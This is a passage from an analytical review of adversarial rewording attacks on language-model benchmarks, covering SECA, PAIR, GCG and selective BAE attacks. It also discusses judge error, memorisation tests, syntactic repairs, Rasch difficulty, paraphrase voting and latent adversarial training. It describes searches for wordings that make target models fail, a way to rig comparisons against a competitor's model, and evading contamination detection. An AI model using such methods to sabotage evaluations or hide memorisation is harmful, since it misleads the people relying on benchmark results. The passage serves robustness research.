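For GPT-5-mini on FaithEval, this gives 0.72 × (1 − 0.703) = 0.21, close to the reported 0.22. Whole-number counts fit the reported figures better. A success rate of 70.3 per cent matches 26 failures among 37 questions, which leaves 11 faithful answers, and 11 out of 50 is exactly 22 per cent. The paper reports 100 examples, but its figures for the commercial models look like results from about 50. With 37 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate against GPT-5-mini runs from about 54 to 83 per cent.

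Success rates are safer to compare than adversarial accuracies, because the reported accuracies don't seem to include the deduction for invalid rewordings. For GCG and Gemma 3 1B on FaithEval, the formula gives 0.562 × (1 − 0.222) = 0.437, and the reported adversarial accuracy is 0.438. But in the separate test of GCG, the judge rejected the rewordings of 60 per cent of the questions. If the main experiment had a similar share of invalid rewordings, adversarial accuracy could not have been above 0.40 under the paper's definition. Sharma and colleagues may have put the original question back whenever the judge rejected a rewording.

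### What kind of failure, and who decides

A language model sorted the failures into five types, and a failure could belong to several types or none. In SECA's attacks on the commercial models, the attacked model reasoned wrongly from the right evidence in 29 per cent of failures and declined to answer or hedged in 23 per cent. It misread documents in 11 per cent, made unsupported claims in 11 per cent, and didn't do what the question asked in 8 per cent. These add up to about 82 per cent, so at least about 18 per cent of the failures fitted none of the types.

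The open models declined to answer more often, in 56 per cent of SECA's successes. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to SECA's search for wordings that made "Unable to answer" more likely. That can't be the whole explanation, because PAIR was not designed to find such wordings and the open models still declined in 44 per cent of its successes. Declining to answer when the document contains the answer is a failure, but a user would probably find it less harmful than an invented fact, and a single success rate doesn't distinguish the two.

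Two annotators checked the judge on 150 random examples, and the judge agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. For whether an answer was unfaithful, Cohen's kappa was 0.80 and 0.86 between the judge and each annotator, and 0.79 between the two annotators. For whether two questions were equivalent, it was 0.68 and 0.64 with the judge, and 0.63 between the annotators.

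The judge's mistakes still affect the success rate. Depending on the annotator, 11 or 19 per cent of the rewordings it accepted weren't equivalent, and 13 or 25 per cent of the answers it called unfaithful were faithful. Both kinds of mistake inflate the rate. The judge also rejected some good rewordings, which lowers the rate. The black-box searches used the judge's grades as a guide, so they may have favoured wordings it graded wrongly.

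Judge errors can also create a difference between models where none exists. If a judge catches a share TPR of the real failures and wrongly reports a share FPR of the good answers as failures, the measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both truly fail half the time, with a judge that is 80 per cent accurate on each. The measured failure rate is 46 per cent for one model and 60 per cent for the other. This happens if, for instance, the judge catches 76 per cent of the first model's failures and wrongly marks 16 per cent of its good answers as failures, while for the second model it catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly marks 30 per cent of good answers.

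Sharma and colleagues tested for this by comparing the judge's performance on answers from its own model, Gemini, with its performance on answers from GPT-5-nano. The judge agreed with people to a similar degree on both, and they concluded that it doesn't favour its own model. According to the second annotator, however, the judge was wrong about 10 per cent of the failures it reported for Gemini and 27 per cent of those it reported for GPT-5-nano. The samples are small, but errors of this size would make GPT-5-nano look less reliable than it is.

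### Rewordings that hurt one model and spare others

Researchers normally search for wordings that make a target model fail, regardless of how other models respond. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) instead looked for changes that make one model fail while the others still answer correctly. They used small open models and 285 MMLU questions, with fixed decoding and unchanged answer options.

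Their most effective method was BAE, which replaces words with alternatives suggested by the language model BERT. Without further restrictions, it lowered the target's score the most but also lowered the other models' scores. They then added a filter that accepts a change only if the target gets the question wrong and the comparison models get it right. The table shows three cases in which this reversed the ranking of two models.

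| Target model | Target's accuracy | Comparison model | Comparison model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 74 → 47% | Mistral 7B | 59 → 51% |
| Qwen2-7B | 74 → 58% | Qwen2-1.5B | 58 → 62% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 69 → 59% | Llama 3.2 3B | 59 → 60% |

The comparison models' scores are stable partly because the filter rejects changes that make them fail. The scores don't show whether the same changes would lower the score of a model that wasn't used in the selection. Several other results in the paper cover only college chemistry questions, and Dubrovsky and colleagues report no significance tests. The 1-point gap between the two Llama models amounts to about three questions.

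BAE can also change what a question means. The paper's experiment with paraphrases is closer to adversarial rephrasing, and its effects were smaller. A language model wrote five paraphrases of each question, and Dubrovsky and colleagues selected those that misled Qwen2.5-7B without changing the other models' answers. The models still lost similar amounts of accuracy, with Qwen losing 6 points, Llama 3.1 8B losing 5 and Mistral 7B losing 4. After two rounds of training the paraphraser on its better and worse attempts, Qwen lost 9 points, Llama 4 and Mistral 1. A third round increased Qwen's loss to 10 points, which left it at 71 per cent, still well above Llama's original 64.

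If researchers search for rewordings that fool one model and then use them to compare several, that model is at a disadvantage. A developer could run the search against a competitor's model and present the test as a neutral robustness benchmark, making the competitor look worse. For a fair comparison, researchers can run a separate search against each model with the same number of tries, or give all the models the same rewordings, chosen without using results from any of them.

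To measure transfer, researchers can also test each model on the rewordings found for the others. The transfer rate from model A to model B is the share of rewordings A fails on that B also gets wrong, counting only questions that B answers correctly in the original wording. Without that restriction, the rate includes questions that B would have gotten wrong anyway, which makes transfer to weak models look higher than it is, as in MASTER's transfer figures. The baseline is B's failure rate on ordinary rewordings of the same questions.

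High transfer can mean that a rewording is hard for many models, or that it asks a different question from the original. If several models give the same "wrong" answer, people should check the rewording first. The rewording has probably kept the original meaning if other models still give the expected answer, which the filter for selective changes requires. But a search that accepts only such rewordings will miss those that mislead every model.

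### What a report has to state

Readers can compare two success rates only if both reports give the same details:

- the exact model and its settings, including temperature and whether it could reason before answering
- how many questions there were, how many the model first answered correctly, and how many times it had to do so
- the maximum number of rewordings per question, answers per rewording and orders of the answer options, and when the search stopped
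- what counts as a failure, with refusals to answer counted separately
- who judged the answers and the rewordings, and how often people agreed with that judge for each model
- how many rewordings were invalid, and whether those questions stayed in the denominator
- how often the model failed with the same number of tries but no search
- a confidence interval, and the success rate at several numbers of tries

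A complete result might read as follows. With fixed decoding, the model answered 150 of 200 questions correctly in the original wording. The search tried up to 30 rewordings of each of those 150 and found apparent failures on 36. Reviewers rejected 6 of these because the rewording had changed the question, leaving failures on 30 of 150, or 20 per cent (95 per cent interval 14 to 27). With 30 ordinary rewordings of each question, reviewed in the same way, the model failed on 18 questions, or 12 per cent, so the search raised the failure rate by 8 percentage points.

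## Finding out why a rewording fails

Even a carefully measured success rate doesn't show why a model fails. Suppose a model solves 24 = 2p but not "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" It may have memorised the equation and its answer during training. The new words or sentence structure may be rare in its training text. The rewording may be harder for people too. Or the model may have barely been able to solve the original equation, so almost any change might have led to an error.

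These explanations make different predictions about which questions suffer most and which repairs work.

| Explanation | Questions that should suffer most | What should repair the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorised the original wording | Public questions that may have been in its training data | Going back to the original wording, but not other clear wordings |
| The words or structure are rare | Those with the least familiar new wording, whether public or not | Common words or a familiar structure, with the rest unchanged |
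| The text is harder for any reader | Those that people also get wrong or answer slowly | A shorter or simpler text |
| The model was near its limit | Those it originally got right only narrowly or some of the time | Several attempts and a vote, or a stronger model |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a rare phrase may cause failures only on questions the model can barely answer. Earlier results don't show which explanations are right. The maths problems that Lu and colleagues put in rare words were also harder to read. Hu and colleagues found that failures were more common on questions Qwen3-32B had only narrowly got right. This fits the last explanation but doesn't show what the new wording did.

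### Memorised questions

Cohen-Inger and colleagues interpreted the drops they measured with C-BOD as overfitting to the benchmark, but all four explanations predict a drop. A better test is to use the same method to reword both public questions and fresh ones written after the model's training ended. The model can't have memorised the fresh questions, so any drop in accuracy from rewording them must have another cause. If the two sets are equally hard, that cause should lower accuracy on the public questions by about as much. Suppose accuracy falls from 90 to 78 per cent on the public questions and from 85 to 80 on the fresh ones. Memorisation could then account for about 7 of the 12 points. SECA's results don't allow this comparison because they cover only MMLU, a public benchmark from 2020.

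Even if the drop is no larger on public questions, the model may have memorised them. It may be able to recall the answers when the questions are reworded, perhaps because its training data included paraphrases of the test. Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy*, found that training the small model Phi-2 on reworded GSM8K questions raised its accuracy on new rewordings of the same questions from 24 to 46 per cent.

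Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, detect this kind of memorisation by preventing the model from writing out its reasoning, for instance by starting its response with "The final answer is". A model that has memorised the answer can still give it, while one that needs to work it out will often fail.

Some models can do a little arithmetic without writing out the steps, so Lan and colleagues also needed reference questions that were just as hard but had different answers. In one original question, Jack has six books in a stack 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, which makes 160 pages per book. In the paraphrase, Maria has a "pile of tomes" with the same measurements. In the reference question, Emily has five notebooks in a stack 15 inches thick, with 90 pages to the inch, which makes 270 pages per notebook.

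They tested two models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-Math. The developers of both models confirm training them on questions from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of competition problems. For comparison, they used GSM1K, a set of school problems similar to those in GSM8K but published after both models' training data ended. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly without writing out its reasoning.

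| Model and questions | Original | Paraphrase | New wording and new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 29.7 | 27.3 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.3 | 30.0 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 49.3 | 43.1 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K (fresh) | 16.0 | – | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K (fresh) | 23.3 | – | 22.2 |

On the questions from their training data, the models did much better with the original numbers than with new ones, and 57 to 70 per cent of that advantage remained after paraphrasing. The models showed no reliable difference on the fresh questions, so new numbers don't seem to make a problem harder in themselves. When the models could write out their reasoning, their accuracy on the originals and the reference versions did not differ significantly, so a normal test would have missed the memorisation.

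Lan and colleagues then created the problem deliberately by training models on six paraphrases of each question in half of a benchmark. When tested on the original wordings, the models were more accurate than before on the half they had seen paraphrased and about as accurate as before on the other half. So a model can do well on a wording it has never seen because it learned the answer from a different wording.

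The reference questions differ from the originals in both wording and numbers. To separate the two effects, researchers would also need to test models on the original wording with new numbers. The table gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for three models that would be hard to tell apart without that test.

| Invented model | Original wording and numbers | New wording only | New numbers only | Both new |
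|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised the exact text | 90 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Memorised the answer in any wording | 90 | 88 | 70 | 70 |
| Has trouble with the new wording | 90 | 70 | 90 | 70 |

A study that only reworded the questions would find the same 20-point drop for the first and third models, although the causes differ. It would rate the second model the most robust, even though that model relies on memory as much as the first does.

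### Rewriting failed problems in a familiar structure

If unfamiliar structure causes failures, putting a failed problem into a structure the model can handle should repair it. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, tested this on four sets of maths word problems, with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and fixed decoding. For each model, they went through these steps:

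1. Collect the problems the model got wrong and those it got right.
2. Parse every problem to get its grammatical structure.
3. Match each failed problem with the solved one that has the most similar grammatical structure.
4. Have Llama 3 8B rewrite the failed problem in the structure of the solved one, keeping its meaning.
5. Give the rewritten problem to the model.

In one example, a dragon breathes fire "within a distance of 1000 feet", and Polly can throw a javelin 400 feet, or three times as far when she holds a gemstone. How far outside the flames can she stand and still hit the dragon? The answer is 200 feet, but the model gave 1,200. It answered correctly after a rewrite that used shorter phrases, such as "within a 1000-foot radius".

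The rewrites recovered between 13 and 32 per cent of the failures on GSM8K.

| Model | Problems failed, of 1,319 | Recovered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 821 | 109 | 13% |
| Granite 7B | 1,002 | 154 | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 682 | 151 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 204 | 57 | 28% |
| Llama 3 8B | 324 | 103 | 32% |

These models evidently could solve some of the problems they had failed. But an ordinary paraphrase might have fixed just as many failures, and Williamson and colleagues didn't test this. For more than a fifth of the GSM8K problems that GPT-4.1 first failed in Faghih and colleagues' study, it appears to have answered correctly in most of the wordings tried, even though nobody had matched the structure of those wordings to anything. The models in the two studies are very different, so this is only a rough guide to what a control group might show.

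Many of the rewrites also shortened the problem. In one original, it's Rachel's birthday, her parents want her to have fun, a circus happens to be in town, and they ask about prices at the ticket booth. In the rewrite, they take her to the circus and buy seven tickets at $44 each. Removing irrelevant details might help any reader, so the result fits the third explanation as well as the second. Some rewrites may also have changed the problem's meaning; one annotator checked only ten pairs, all of them successes.

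Williamson and colleagues also measured whether failed problems have more complex syntax. Their measure comes from Dependency Locality Theory, an account of why some sentences are harder for people to process. It has three parts:

- Discourse cost is 1 for each noun, name, number or verb.
- Integration cost is the number of such words between a word and the word it depends on.
- Storage cost is the number of grammatical expectations still open at a given word, such as a subject waiting for its verb.

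They combine these into a single score:

score = (total integration / total discourse) + (highest storage / number of words) + total discourse

On GSM8K, the solved problems scored about 23 on average, and the failed ones averaged 2.8 to 5.2 points higher. The difference was statistically significant for all five models. On MultiArith, a simpler and more uniform set, it was significant only for Qwen.

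The paper describes the score as independent of length, but its last term counts content words and outweighs the other two. For "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday", that term is 5, while the two ratios together add about 1 at most. The difference on GSM8K therefore mostly means that the failed problems contained a few more nouns, numbers and verbs. Such problems tend to need more arithmetic steps, so the models may have failed them because the maths was harder.

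### Easy, medium and hard questions

The idea that a model was near its limit can be made more exact with the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It gives the probability that someone with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty d as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

If θ and d are equal, the probability of a correct answer is 50 per cent. Suppose a new wording adds 0.6 to the difficulty of every question. If θ was 3 above d, the probability falls from 95 to 92 per cent. If θ was only 0.5 above d, it falls from 62 to 48 per cent. The second drop is about four times as large because θ was closer to d.

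*RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to train a model that rewrites maths problems to make them harder. It first estimates the difficulty of 2,000 problems from the answers of 35 language models, then trains a ranker to predict which of two problems is harder. The ranker's predictions provide half the reward for training Qwen3-8B to write harder versions. The other half comes from GPT-5-mini, which checks whether the rewrites are correct. The ranker is only moderately accurate, scoring 72 per cent on a measure where guessing gives 50. RIDE estimates difficulty for models in general, so it doesn't search for failures of a particular target model.

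Li and colleagues applied the rewriter to 40 problems from AMC 2023 and 30 from AIME 2024, two American competitions. Some rewrites add steps or constraints, while others make only what Li and colleagues call surface changes. They sorted the problems with surface changes into three levels by how well ten language models had done on the originals.

| Level | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on surface rewrites | Drop in points | Added difficulty (d) |
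|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80.0% | 68.6% | 11.4 | 0.61 |
| Medium | 68.6% | 55.7% | 12.9 | 0.55 |
| Hard | 62.5% | 43.8% | 18.8 | 0.76 |

The last column, which isn't in the paper, uses the Rasch formula to convert the two accuracies into a difference in difficulty. The formula is only approximate for group averages.

Li and colleagues argue that accuracy falls by similar amounts at all three difficulty levels, so the cause must be a lack of robustness rather than difficulty. But accuracy falls more than one and a half times as much on hard problems as on easy ones, and they report no test of whether the levels differ. The pattern is roughly what the Rasch model predicts if rewriting makes every problem somewhat harder for the language models and lowers accuracy most on problems near the limit of their ability. The percentages would fit a sample of only 22 problems, seven or eight per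 level, so the differences between levels could also be due to chance.

"Surface" here covers distracting information and changed numbers as well as new wording, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of rewording alone. The paper also assumes, without testing anyone, that these changes leave the problems equally hard for people. It offers a significant McNemar's test as evidence that the drop comes from the models' lack of robustness, but that test only shows that more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This would also happen if the new versions were harder for everyone.

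### Larger models and reasoning models

Li and colleagues also tested 23 models on the complete rewritten competitions, including the deeper changes. The table shows how many problems some of the models solved before and after the rewriting.

| Model | AIME 2024, of 30 | AMC 2023, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 → 27 | 40 → 40 |
| Grok 4 | 30 → 29 | 40 → 38 |
| GPT-5 | 28 → 26 | 40 → 40 |
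| DeepSeek V3.1, with reasoning | 28 → 25 | 40 → 40 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, without reasoning | 18 → 17 | 35 → 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 8 → 3 | 28 → 24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 → 2 | 19 → 14 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9 → 1 | 23 → 18 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 3 → 1 | 15 → 8 |

The strongest models lost little, which is expected if most of these problems are well within their ability. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters lost most of the few AIME problems it had solved, so size alone didn't protect a model. The DeepSeek results with and without reasoning come closest to isolating the effect of reasoning. With reasoning, the model solved many more problems, but it lost three on AIME, compared with one without reasoning, and none on AMC, compared with one. Those differences are too small to show whether reasoning makes a model less sensitive to the changes.

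Memorisation could explain some of the losses, because both competitions were public and many rewrites have new answers. If Llama 4 Scout had memorised several AIME answers, they would be wrong for those rewrites. The deeper changes also make some problems harder mathematically, so these results probably overstate the effect of wording.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and none was tested on rewordings chosen because that same model failed on them. The best evidence on how reasoning models handle rewordings found by search is still MASTER's small test on AIME 2025, in which the rewrites could also add distracting information.

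### Voting over several wordings

A model that fails on one wording of a problem may still solve it when it is worded differently. *Paraphrase and Solve* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to extend self-consistency, an earlier method that samples many answers to the same question and takes the most frequent one. The new method has the model paraphrase the problem first, divides the same total number of answers among the paraphrases, and takes a vote over all of them.

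In one GSM8K problem, Lauren saves 20 per cent of her $100,000 salary and wants to live on 40 per cent of it for 20 years of retirement. She needs $800,000 and saves $20,000 a year, so she has to work another 40 years. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave this answer in only 2 of 40 attempts. Its most frequent answer was 1.54 years, which it gave 8 times. When a paraphrase put her salary next to her savings rate ("saving 20% of her current salary of $100,000"), all 40 attempts were correct.

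The table uses invented counts to show how a vote could work with four wordings and ten answers to each. Wordings A to C behave much like the original, and D behaves much like the successful paraphrase.

| Wording | "40" | "1.54" | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 22, with no answer more than 3 times |

The vote picks 40, even though three of the four wordings mislead the model, because the wrong answers are spread out. If A, B and C had each produced "1.54" five times, that answer would have won 15 to 12. Zhou and colleagues found that paraphrases that lowered accuracy on GSM8K usually scattered GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and much less often concentrated them on a single wrong one.

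On 300 GSM8K problems, voting over 40 answers to the original wording gave GPT-3.5 Turbo an accuracy of 76.3 per cent. Voting over 40 answers to a single paraphrase gave 72.2 per cent, and voting over five answers to each of eight paraphrases gave 79.3 per cent. The paraphrases weren't easier on average, so the gain must come from combining them. On two other benchmarks, adding randomness by raising the sampling temperature left overall accuracy unchanged or lowered it. With a version of the method that showed it examples of successful paraphrases, GPT-4 gained between 0 and 4 points on samples of 100 problems.

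A successful vote is evidence that the model can solve the problem and that the failure depends on the wording, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the wording. In another example, Jenna "has 4 roommates" and they split a monthly bill of $100. The expected answer is $240 a year each, for five people, but GPT-3.5 Turbo usually answered $300, as if only four were paying. When the problem was paraphrased to say that Jenna shares the apartment with "4 other people" who split the bill equally, the share of correct answers rose from 15 to 95 per cent. People might well make the same mistake with the original, so the paraphrase may have worked because it is clearer.

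Zhou and colleagues didn't apply voting to rewordings found by search. The model would have to paraphrase a question it may already have misunderstood, and it could carry the misunderstanding into every paraphrase. If the vote still succeeded, the model would be failing only on a narrow set of wordings.

### Training on shifted representations

A more permanent fix is to train the model to better handle the wordings it handles worst. Fu and Barez (2025) do this in *Same Question, Different Words* without writing any paraphrases. Instead, they change the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers it computes as it processes a text.

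Latent adversarial paraphrasing is a training method motivated by a pattern in Llama 2 13B's responses to the 100 queries in RobustAlpacaEval and their paraphrases. The paraphrase with the worst response tended to have a hidden state further from that of the original query, and this distance had a correlation of 0.36 with the loss of quality. The method therefore adds a shift δ to the hidden states to stand in for a difficult paraphrase. Training alternates between two loops.

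The inner loop keeps the model fixed and looks for a large shift:

maximise ‖δ‖, where |loss with δ − loss without δ| ≤ ε

‖δ‖ is the size of the shift, and the loss measures how improbable a good response from the training data is under the model. The limit ε on the change in loss is meant to preserve the query's meaning, on the assumption that a paraphrase shouldn't make a good response much less probable. A multiplier λ enforces the limit. It grows when the loss changes by more than ε, which increases the penalty for further violations, and shrinks when the change is below ε.

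The outer loop keeps the shift fixed and adjusts the model's weights to make the good response more probable despite the shift. Some training examples go through ordinary fine-tuning instead of the two loops.

Fu and Barez had GPT-4o mini compare the models' responses with GPT-4's. A model's worst-case win rate is its estimated chance of beating GPT-4 on the wording of each query where that chance is lowest, averaged over the queries. The table gives the rates in per cent.

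| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Latent adversarial paraphrasing | Best other method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.44 | 1.99 | 3.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 1.59 | 1.85 |
| Llama 2 13B (40 queries) | 0.04 | 4.01 | 2.50 |

The gains over ordinary fine-tuning are between about 0.5 and 4 points, and for two of the three models another method did better. For Llama 3 8B, the best alternative trained the model to respond in the same way to different paraphrases. The results also vary a good deal. In a separate experiment in the paper, which removes parts of the method one at a time, the full method's worst-case rate on Llama 3 8B is 4.98 per cent instead of 1.99, a difference several times the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning on that model. Even after this training, the models did much worse on the worst wordings than on the best, where Llama 3 8B had a win rate of about 50 per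 cent.

The distances are consistent with the idea that unfamiliar wording moves the model's hidden states to a region where the model performs badly. But a paraphrase that drops a detail or is hard to follow could move them just as far. The training results don't rule this out either, because a shift in hidden states has no text that someone could read to check whether the question still means the same thing and is understandable to a person.

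### Comparing repairs on the same failures

Almost any change to a failed question will correct some wrong answers, so a repair has to be compared with arbitrary changes. Researchers could search for rewordings that the model gets wrong, take 100 that people have confirmed as valid, and change each one in several ways. The table shows invented results, with answers sampled at random, so repeating a question can change the answer.

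| What the model receives | Correct answers, of 100 |
|---|---|
| The same rewording again | 10 |
| An ordinary paraphrase of the rewording | 45 |
| More common words in the same structure | 50 |
| The same words in a more familiar structure | 75 |

Asking again repairs 10 failures, so those were partly due to chance. An ordinary paraphrase repairs 45, and using common words repairs only slightly more. Using a familiar structure repairs 30 more than the ordinary paraphrase, so structure matters much more than vocabulary in this example. Without the second row for comparison, we would have credited common words with repairing half the failures.

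The paraphrases need care, because one written by a language model may already contain more common words. All the versions should be about the same length, or the familiar structure might help only because it is shorter. A trial with people, like the one outlined earlier, could show whether the new structure is easier for any reader.
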